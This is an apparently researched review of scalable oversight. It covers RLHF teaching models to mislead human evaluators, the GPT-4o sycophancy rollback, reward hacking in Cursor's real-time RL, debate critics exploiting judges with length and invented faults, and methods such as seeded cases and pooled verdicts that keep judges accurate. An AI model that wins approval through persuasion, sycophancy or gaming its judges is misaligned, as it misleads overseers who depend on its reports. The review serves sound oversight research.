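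In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on proxies for human approval and then asked people to judge the results. In one task, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The 35 evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one.

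| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general user preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed after training, but the models made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators could easily spot. Before training, wrong arguments often contradicted themselves, and wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, the wrong arguments were more consistent, and some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators tried.

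Serious flaws in the question-answering experiment weaken its support for the claim that training removes signs of error without removing errors. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll describe them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). During training, the software cut the passages so short that the model lacked the information to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward model did not receive the passages, so it could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

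Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the general-preferences version with full passages and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, the model learned little. Accuracy no longer fell as reward rose, however, so the short passages may not fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. The original team's reply, included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, said that shortening texts is common in practice and that they withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate judges with too little time to read them.

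The dispute helps to show when the signs judges have learned to rely on are likely to become less reliable. If the model can find the right answer and the judge can recognise it, being right is a good way to win approval. If either condition fails, as both may on the hardest questions, the model can win more approval by becoming persuasive.

Training on approval has also caused problems in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt the new version was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked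 it, and OpenAI trusted the users. The testers had not identified sycophancy as the problem, but their doubts suggest that experienced judges can notice problems that ordinary approval ratings don't reveal.

### How fast the judge and the model adapt

A judge could keep up with a changing model by finding new signs of whether an argument can be trusted as the old ones stop working. Whether this works depends on how many cases the judge sees between model updates and whether the judge finds out the right answers.

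In the example above, a judge who suspects overconfident wording and gets outcome feedback needs about 20 verdicts to confirm that arguments worded this way are wrong more often. After one round of training, the judge would need about 110 verdicts to notice that the arguments they accept are wrong more often than before. Both figures use the same rough test as before, a gap of twice its standard error. Participants in Michael and colleagues' study gave about 22 verdicts each, which is enough to learn such a sign but too few to notice it becoming less reliable.

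The judge could notice within 20 arguments, without any feedback, that the wording itself had become rarer. But this would also happen if the adviser had become more careful about its facts, so the judge could easily take the change as a reason to trust the adviser more.

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks. A full-time judge with outcome feedback could easily give 110 verdicts between updates. But updates can come much faster. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its coding model on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. No individual could relearn the model's weaknesses that quickly.

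Cursor's users provide a partial safeguard, because they notice when code doesn't work. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking, in which a model gains reward without doing its task better, is a bigger risk in this kind of training but also harder to get away with. Their model once learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. The researchers noticed the drop in edits and changed the reward. People who judge arguments without learning the outcome would have more trouble noticing such a change.

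*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) analyses a similar contest between people who set a rule and others who adapt to it. For example, if a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers should write emails that get past it. If its owner retrains it every few hours while spammers change their emails only once a week, spammers should choose emails that will still work after the filter has reacted. Under the paper's assumptions, the slower side does best by choosing a strategy that still works once the faster side has fully adapted.

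A human judge adapts more slowly than a frequently updated model. The judge should therefore look for signs that would still separate right arguments from wrong ones after the model had adapted to them, rather than react to each new habit. The mathematics behind this advice assumes that each side has a single best response to the other. That may not be true of people and language models, but the advice seems sensible without the mathematics.

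Developers can also refresh the reward model more often. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, estimated the benefit from a formula for how a model's true score changes as training moves it a distance d from where it started. In a single stage, the score is d(α − β log d), where α and β are constants fitted to experiments. If developers divide the same distance into k stages and fit a new reward model for each, the total becomes

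d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain from refreshing is therefore βd log k. Going from one stage to two helps as much as going from two to four, and refreshing does not reduce the errors already included in α. The formula must fail when k is large enough, since log k grows without limit. Wolf and colleagues likewise found that the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and that a little over-optimisation (raising the reward model's score while lowering true quality) remained after four.

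Both calculations treat the simulated judge's preferences as the truth. Fresh verdicts corrected the reward model's mistakes about what the judge preferred but could not correct the judge's own mistakes.

### Training against an opponent

Debate could make the judge's task easier because an opponent that trains alongside the adviser can keep finding new errors, even if the judge never learns. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI model replaces the human judge. The judge, the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did not change during training. The experiment shows how debate affects a judge that cannot learn, but provides no direct evidence about people or about recalibrating trust.

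A stronger model learned to solve competition-style maths problems. In the baseline, the judge read each solution and decided whether the final answer was right. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which wrote a short critique for the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured it, for example, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the right answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison version that trained on them directly.

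Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for training on the right answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. Its two-point gain over the baseline is small and comes from only four debate runs and three baseline runs.

The larger difference came after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts matched the right answers less and less. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solver's work contained one trick that had nothing to do with mathematics. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer. This matters because developers without the right answers cannot tell when to stop training.

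In preliminary tests, debate did no better than the baseline when the critic did not train alongside the solver, so the critic apparently had to keep learning too. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, its verdicts deteriorated faster, but letting the solver reply to the critique made up for much of the loss.

In debate, the critic also exploited the judge's preference for long answers. Without a word limit, its critiques became much longer and it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to exploited judges unless developers restrict the debaters. Their limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but such limits can stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

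Another of their results supports the worry that persuasion is easier to learn than truth. Gains in reward carried over to new problems better when the model trained on the judge's verdicts than when it trained on the right answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar errors on many problems, whereas each problem may need different mathematics. A trick learned on a few questions could therefore work on many others.

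A judge can also be too hard to persuade. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, even though the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers suspect the judge was too inconsistent or too stubborn. If stubbornness was the cause, a human judge who has become generally sceptical might also give honest advisers little to learn from.

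### Debate as a source of reward labels

Developers can also use debate just to produce more accurate verdicts, which then serve as rewards. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on programming and logic problems with five pairs of AI models, each with a weaker judge and a stronger debater. They did not train any model on the verdicts, so the study measures only the quality of the reward.

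Adding a critic improved verdicts over consultancy in three of the five pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weights right and wrong answers equally. In those pairs, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as in consultancy. Training needs this kind of improvement because accepting a wrong answer rewards the reasoning behind it.

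Debate failed when the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge summarised the criticism instead of checking it. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge verified claims in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but in only 31% under debate.

Elasky and colleagues give an example of each outcome in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. In the first, a program had to build a tree with a given total of subtree sizes. The critic pointed out that the program would accept a total of three for a tree with three nodes, when the minimum is five. The judge checked the arithmetic and changed its verdict. In the second, the critic correctly said that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrongly claimed that the program handled zero separately, and it accepted the wrong answer.

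### Signs that are hard to fake

An adviser can remove overconfident wording from a wrong argument as easily as from a right one. A sign that an argument is wrong should stay useful for longer if it is harder to remove from wrong arguments than from right ones. Suppose that half of the adviser's arguments are wrong, and that 60% of the wrong arguments and 20% of the right ones lack a verified supporting quotation. With training, the adviser finds quotations for most of its right arguments, and the share without one falls to 5%. For wrong arguments the share falls only to 50%, because the text often contains nothing suitable. Training would then make the lack of a quotation a slightly more useful sign, raising the accuracy of a judge who rejects only unsupported arguments from 70% to 72.5%.

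*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports a similar result with an AI judge that stayed fixed while the debaters trained. By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, and the judge was four percentage points more accurate. Consultants trained to persuade the same judge quoted about 70% less, though the drop was barely statistically significant, and the judge became no more accurate.

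The debaters' skills also carried over to another AI judge. Across versions of the debaters, success with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants had apparently learned to exploit one judge's weaknesses, while the debaters had learned to argue in ways that worked more generally. But two AI judges may share weaknesses, so the high correlation does not prove that the debaters' arguments were sound.

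Software can verify that a quotation appears in a story, but not that it supports the conclusion. The models in Wen and colleagues' study sometimes picked passages selectively to defend wrong answers.

Breaking an argument into steps helps only if someone checks them. When Kenton and colleagues made the solver present its work in short numbered steps, without a critic, accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. The format made the solutions look easier to check, but the judge's verdicts still became less reliable. Even finding a flawed step does not prove the answer wrong, because models in Elasky and colleagues' pilot debates on mathematics often reached correct answers through illogical reasoning.

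An opponent's unanswered objection is more useful if the judge can test it, as with the tree that needed a total of at least five. If the judge cannot, a bluff may work just as well. The critic facing Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge often invented faults, and the judge was easily swayed. Later exchanges do not always add much. Arnesen and colleagues' judge was as accurate after one round as after two, although neither debater had seen the other's argument in the first round. Elasky and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message.

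## Keeping long-serving judges accurate

Judges who seldom learn the right answer cannot rely on experience to keep them accurate, especially when the AI adapts to their verdicts. The organisation that employs them has to help, and most forms of help take time that the judges could spend on ordinary cases. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists limited attention as one of five bottlenecks in the human supervision of AI.

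### Why judges miss rare errors

As an AI improves, its judges see wrong arguments less often, and people are poor at catching things they rarely see. In an experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. People also look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

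*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons between searches with rare and with common targets. Rarity had no reliable effect on d', a measure of how well people distinguish targets from non-targets, but it made people much less willing to report a target. Professional screeners and radiologists showed no clear advantage over novices. Less precise studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

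For a judge of AI arguments, the target is a wrong argument. A judge who becomes reluctant to report wrong arguments has a higher c and accepts arguments too readily. Some of this leniency is sensible, because most alarms about a very reliable AI will be false. It becomes dangerous when missing an error does much more harm than raising a false alarm.

### Seeded cases

Airports address the problem with Threat Image Projection, which many countries require. The software adds an image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a traveller's bag. Screeners who spot it learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

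*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such images also help people find real targets. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. When the researchers added 50 test displays with feedback, the students found more of the real targets. In a later experiment with two possible targets, detection rose from 68% to 76%.

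The researchers found no increase in false alarms. However, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier team tried seven remedies and only one, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, improved detection. These bursts also increased false alarms. The two results may be compatible. If false alarms start at 1%, a change in threshold large enough to raise detection from 68% to 76% would raise them only to about 1.8%, which is easy to miss.

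Eye tracking suggests that a change in threshold explains only part of the effect. With test displays, students failed to look at the target in 12.5% of the displays that contained one, down from 17.8%. They looked first at shapes resembling the target that had appeared most often in the tests, and did not inspect more shapes overall.

Test displays made up between a sixth and a quarter of the students' work in these experiments, and the benefit might be smaller if an organisation used a lower share. A fourth experiment suggested that test displays help by making targets seem more common, not through feedback alone. If an AI is wrong in 1% of ordinary cases and one case in twenty is a planted error, judges will see a wrong argument about 6% of the time. They may stay more alert, but they may also reject more correct arguments.

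An organisation should also compare seeding test cases with adding a second judge. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that seeding test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

### Which cases should get feedback

Outcome feedback can make rare errors harder to catch. Caruso and colleagues found that rarity shifted people's thresholds more when they got feedback on every trial, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Judges who learned the outcome of every ordinary case would similarly keep seeing that a reliable AI had been right. But in Jones and colleagues' experiments, judges learned to distrust a bad adviser only when they got feedback.

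Giving judges quick feedback on seeded cases, which contain planted errors, is a reasonable compromise. It shows them what errors look like without hundreds of confirmations that the AI was right. But judges also need to know how often the AI is wrong on ordinary cases, or the planted errors will make it seem less accurate than it is.

Experimenters have also reduced misses by falsely telling people that they had missed targets. In a mammography task, exaggerating people's misses made them too quick to report cancer. An organisation that tried this would also risk its judges finding out and ignoring later feedback.

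### How many known cases it takes

A planted error is a wrong argument that the organisation has prepared to test the judge. To test the AI, the organisation instead has to ask it questions with known answers and let it choose which answer to defend. The number of known cases needed to notice that an error rate has risen from p₀ to p₁ is roughly

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

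The value 1.645 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise.

A judge needs about 29 known cases to notice that an AI's error rate has doubled from 20% to 40%. Noticing a rise from 1% to 3% takes about 236, though the formula slightly underestimates the number needed for such rare errors. If one case in twenty is seeded, the judge will have to give about 580 verdicts in the first example and 4,700 in the second. A judge who gave as few verdicts as Michael and colleagues' participants would see about one seeded case.

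A team can share the work because every judge is dealing with the same AI. Twenty judges would need to give only 29 verdicts each to notice the rise from 20% to 40%, or 236 each to notice the rise from 1% to 3%. No single judge would have seen enough to notice the change, so the organisation would have to combine the results and tell them. Pooling works less well for planted errors, since one judge may miss many more than another. If a judge normally accepts 20% of planted errors, it takes 29 planted errors to notice that this judge has started accepting 40%.

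### Easy cases and hard ones

The main objection to seeded cases is that they are easier than the cases that matter. An organisation needs judges most for questions it can't answer itself, and it can't use those questions as seeded cases. Good results on seeded cases could therefore give false reassurance about the others.

Becker and colleagues tested whether practice with one kind of target helps people find another. Students searched for either a T or an O, and for 67 of them every test display contained the same letter. They became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. Students improved slightly at finding a letter even when it appeared in only a fifth of the test displays. In the earlier study with bursts of frequent targets, people looked for guns and knives, and practice helped even though the practice pictures differed from the real ones. Practice seems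 to help people find new examples of the kinds of target they have practised, but not other kinds.

If this applies to arguments, a judge whose seeded cases all contain arithmetic slips may check the arithmetic carefully and still miss a misleading quotation. An organisation should therefore plant errors of every kind it knows about, though it cannot plant kinds that nobody has thought of.

Lessons from easy cases sometimes carry over to hard ones, as they did in Unkelbach's experiments. These lessons improve verdicts on hard cases only if the feature judges learned to use still separates right arguments from wrong ones in those cases.

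An organisation can take a case whose answer is known and make it hard by withholding information from the judge, as researchers did in the debates about science-fiction stories. It can also pick ordinary cases at random after the verdict and pay experts to investigate them thoroughly. These random audits cost more per case, but they avoid choosing easy questions, and the AI cannot recognise them as tests when it writes its argument. They still leave out questions that the experts cannot settle.

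### Drift and rotation

Judges can gradually change their standards without noticing. The closest evidence comes from experiments, described by Caruso and colleagues, in which people classified images while one category became rarer. Without feedback, people widened that category to include borderline cases they would earlier have left out, but with feedback they narrowed it.

A judge might start to treat loose wording as an error once serious errors become rare. This could look like growing distrust of the AI, although the judge has only changed what they count as an error. The effect may be small in practice. It was weak when people classified skin lesions, and in a study of cancer cells, people who got no feedback did not reliably shift in either direction.

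Replacing judges regularly would limit drift but bring in people who are easier to persuade. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers became harder to persuade within half an hour, so new judges could probably catch up by practicing on seeded cases. Finding skilled judges takes more work. Khan and colleagues' selection process required about 69 practice verdicts for every judge they kept.

New judges do have the advantage of not remembering the AI's previous version. In Guo and Yang's model, a person with long experience of a reliable machine adjusts more slowly than a newcomer when a worse machine replaces it. If an organisation plans to rotate judges, a major update to the AI is therefore a good time to do it.

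The best reason to rotate judges is that an AI trained on one group's verdicts can learn that group's habits. New judges help only if their habits differ, and their habits may be similar if the old judges train them or everyone follows the same written guidelines.

Replacing a few judges at a time would keep most of the skill. The organisation could also hold back a group of judges whose verdicts never enter training. If the AI is learning to win the training judges' approval without becoming more accurate, its approval rate should rise more with them than with the held-back group. Detecting a gap between 80% and 65% approval would take about 110 verdicts from each group, with the same error rates as before.

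Arnesen and colleagues found a similar pattern when their consultants argued before AI judges. But testing with a held-back group of judges cannot reveal a weakness that the group shares with the training judges.

### Pooling verdicts

Several judges can also answer the same question independently. In Khan and colleagues' main test, a single judge's verdict after a debate was right 88% of the time. Pooling verdicts and weighting each by the judge's confidence raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%, reaching 98% with six votes.

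If judges make independent errors, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

where p is the accuracy of each judge. With p at 88%, this gives 96%, and the equivalent figure for five judges is almost 99%. The human judges therefore came close to what independence predicts. But the test had only 47 questions, so the difference between 95% and 98% is about one question. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from cancelling judges' mistakes and how much from cancelling those of honest debaters, who might find a key quotation in one debate and miss it in another.

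In Carro and colleagues' study, pooling judges' votes weighted by confidence added only about four points of accuracy. The pooled votes were right 65.3% of the time after a debate, compared with about 61% for individual judges in the same data. Pooled votes were right 45.8% of the time before the debate, so most of the rise came from the debate itself. The pooled percentages come from 72 group verdicts, too few to rule out chance. Discussion after the debate did not help, as individual accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

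Whether to give confident judges more weight is an open question on the research agenda of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. It makes sense only if confident judges are right more often, and not all of them are. An organisation can instead use seeded cases to measure judges' accuracy and weight them by it. If judges make independent errors, the best weight for a judge who is right with probability p is log[p / (1 − p)]. A judge who is right 90% of the time should then outweigh five who are each right 60% of the time.

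Pooling verdicts takes extra work, so an organisation may want to use it only for doubtful cases. In Khan and colleagues' static debates, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and these were right 94% of the time. The less confident verdicts must have been right about 77% of the time. Sending only the less confident cases to two more judges would take 70 extra verdicts per 100 questions, instead of 200 for a panel of three on every question, but it would not catch mistakes that judges made confidently.

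### When judges share an error

Pooling fails on questions that mislead most of the judges. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time overall. The table compares two panels of such judges. In the first, the judges' errors are independent. The second faces 80 ordinary questions, which each judge gets right 80% of the time, and 20 misleading ones, which each judge gets right 30% of the time.

| Judges | Accuracy with independent errors | Ordinary questions | Misleading questions | Ordinary and misleading combined |
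|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 90% | 22% | 76% |
| 7 | 87% | 97% | 13% | 80% |
| Very many | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |

On misleading questions, about 70% of a large panel will choose the wrong answer, so adding judges makes the panel worse. Even a clear majority does not guarantee that the panel is right. Training an AI on the panel's verdicts gives it an incentive to make more questions misleading.

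Khan and colleagues found that taking the majority of several votes from an AI judge raised its accuracy by four points in debates but slightly lowered it in consultancies, where every vote relied on the same one-sided argument.

The benefit of adding judges depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small AI models as judges, gives the variance of a panel's error as proportional to

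ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

where K is the number of judges, ε is each judge's error rate and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. By this measure, K judges are worth K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ] independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.3, seven judges are worth 2.5 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than 3.3.

AI judges have much higher correlations. On one benchmark, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 in panels from a single model. Even at 0.66, a very large panel is worth only about 1.5 independent judges. Panels that mixed models also did worse than independent judges would. In *SLMJury*, the best panel of three beat the best single judge by just 0.06 percentage points. An organisation therefore cannot make up for a shortage of human judges just by adding AI ones.

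Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), according to Carro and colleagues, that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries could reduce this risk. With a diverse jury, an argument designed for one judge's weakness would also have to persuade people without that weakness. The paper's argument is theoretical and concerns the worst case. A debater who can steer the debate towards claims that the whole jury misjudges may win even if the jury is accurate on average.

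Carro and colleagues found some evidence that diversity helps panels of AI judges. After discussion, the accuracy of judges on diverse seven-member panels rose from 58% to 64%, while on single-model panels it fell from 51% to 48%. In the single-model panels, judges in a minority gave up right answers more often than they gave up wrong ones. Judges on the diverse panels differed in both model and assigned persona, so either could explain the gain.

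Human panels need judges who make different mistakes. People from different countries or professions may still share a misconception, so an organisation can use seeded cases to find the judges whose errors overlap least and put them together. It should also record each judge's vote before any discussion, so that one persuasive member cannot spread a mistake to the rest.

### Monitoring discrimination and the threshold

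Seeded cases also let an organisation track d' and c for each judge. *Can we trust the judge*, a forum post, proposes using signal detection theory in this way for human judges of debates. Accuracy alone does not show whether a judge mostly accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones. Elasky and colleagues found that accepting wrong answers made up at least 70% of AI judges' errors in 14 of 20 settings, but that their weakest judge made both kinds of mistake about equally often.

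In a debate, c can measure a judge's preference for one side but not general wariness. If the organisation counts choosing the first speaker as acceptance, c is negative for a judge who favours the first speaker. The organisation can check for a preference for the longer or more confident argument in the same way.

Changes in c are easier to detect than changes in d'. Suppose an organisation compares two periods, each with 50 right and 50 wrong seeded arguments. A move from the lenient judge's threshold in the earlier example to the moderate judge's would be about three times its standard error. A fall from the discerning judge's d' to the lenient judge's would do more damage but would be just under twice its standard error. If one case in twenty is seeded, a judge would have to give 2,000 verdicts in each period, so checks on individual judges can catch only large changes.

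When c moves and d' does not, the organisation should first work out whether the new threshold suits the AI. If the AI's error rate is e, and accepting a wrong argument does w times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the best threshold is

c = log[w × e / (1 − e)] / d'

with the natural logarithm. Suppose that e is 5%, w is 19 and d' is 1.28. The best c is then zero. If the AI's error rate doubles to 10%, the best c rises to 0.58, close to that of the strict judge in the earlier example. A judge who has moved that far may simply have noticed that the AI is getting worse.

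If neither the AI's reliability nor the harm from mistakes has changed, more practice at finding flaws is unlikely to correct a judge's threshold. The organisation should tell the judge the AI's current error rate and how harmful each type of mistake is relative to the other, then measure c again. If judges report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting arguments, software can adjust the cut-off. When developers use verdicts only to compare two arguments from the same AI, a uniform change in strictness cancels out and needs no correction.

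A fall in d' is more serious, and the organisation needs to know whether the judge or the AI has changed. It can test this by mixing in arguments from an older version of the AI, choosing ones the judge has not seen. If the judge has become less accurate on both old and new arguments, the cause is probably fatigue, haste or lost skill, and rest or training may help. If the judge has become less accurate only on new arguments, the AI may have learned to avoid the signs that the judge relied on. The judge then needs new ways to check the AI's arguments, or an opponent to point out the errors.

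### Showing judges the AI's track record

Judges set their thresholds better if they know how often the AI is right. But a single accuracy figure can also lead them to trust everything the AI says. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and the discerning judge from the earlier example thinks an argument is wrong. That argument still has about a 70% chance of being right. A judge who wants only to be accurate should therefore accept every argument, so their reading adds nothing.

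*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who knew that an AI was usually but not always right. In one study, participants researched the AI's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Since all participants knew the AI was usually right, the study can't show how much of the effect came from that knowledge. It does show that letting people check an answer is not enough to prevent misplaced trust.

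Another of their studies, with 192 participants, used questions that the AI answered correctly 75% of the time. Some participants read the AI's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. Reading both arguments improved accuracy when the AI's own answer was wrong but gave no overall advantage. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any method of oversight with simply deferring to the AI, which would have been right 75% of the time here.

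They also reanalysed earlier data in which people working with an AI had outperformed either people or the AI working alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the AI for more than one turn were less likely to be right. The researchers suggest that part of the joint success may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the AI. That strategy no longer improves on the AI alone once the AI can correctly answer every question the judge can.

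A more detailed record can help judges without encouraging them to accept everything. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time on questions that involve calculations, which make up about a fifth of the total, and 99% of the time on the rest. Its average is then about 95%. If the discerning judge thinks an argument based on a calculation is wrong, the argument has only a 33% chance of being right, so the judge should reject it. The same judge should usually accept arguments on other subjects, unless accepting a wrong one would be very harmful.

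The organisation can also ask judges to assess the argument before they see the AI's record. This keeps their assessment separate from their opinion of the AI, and a formula can combine the two afterwards. The record should show the number of cases behind each figure and restart after a major update. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, judges who knew that an adviser had always been right were more likely to follow it when it argued for something false.
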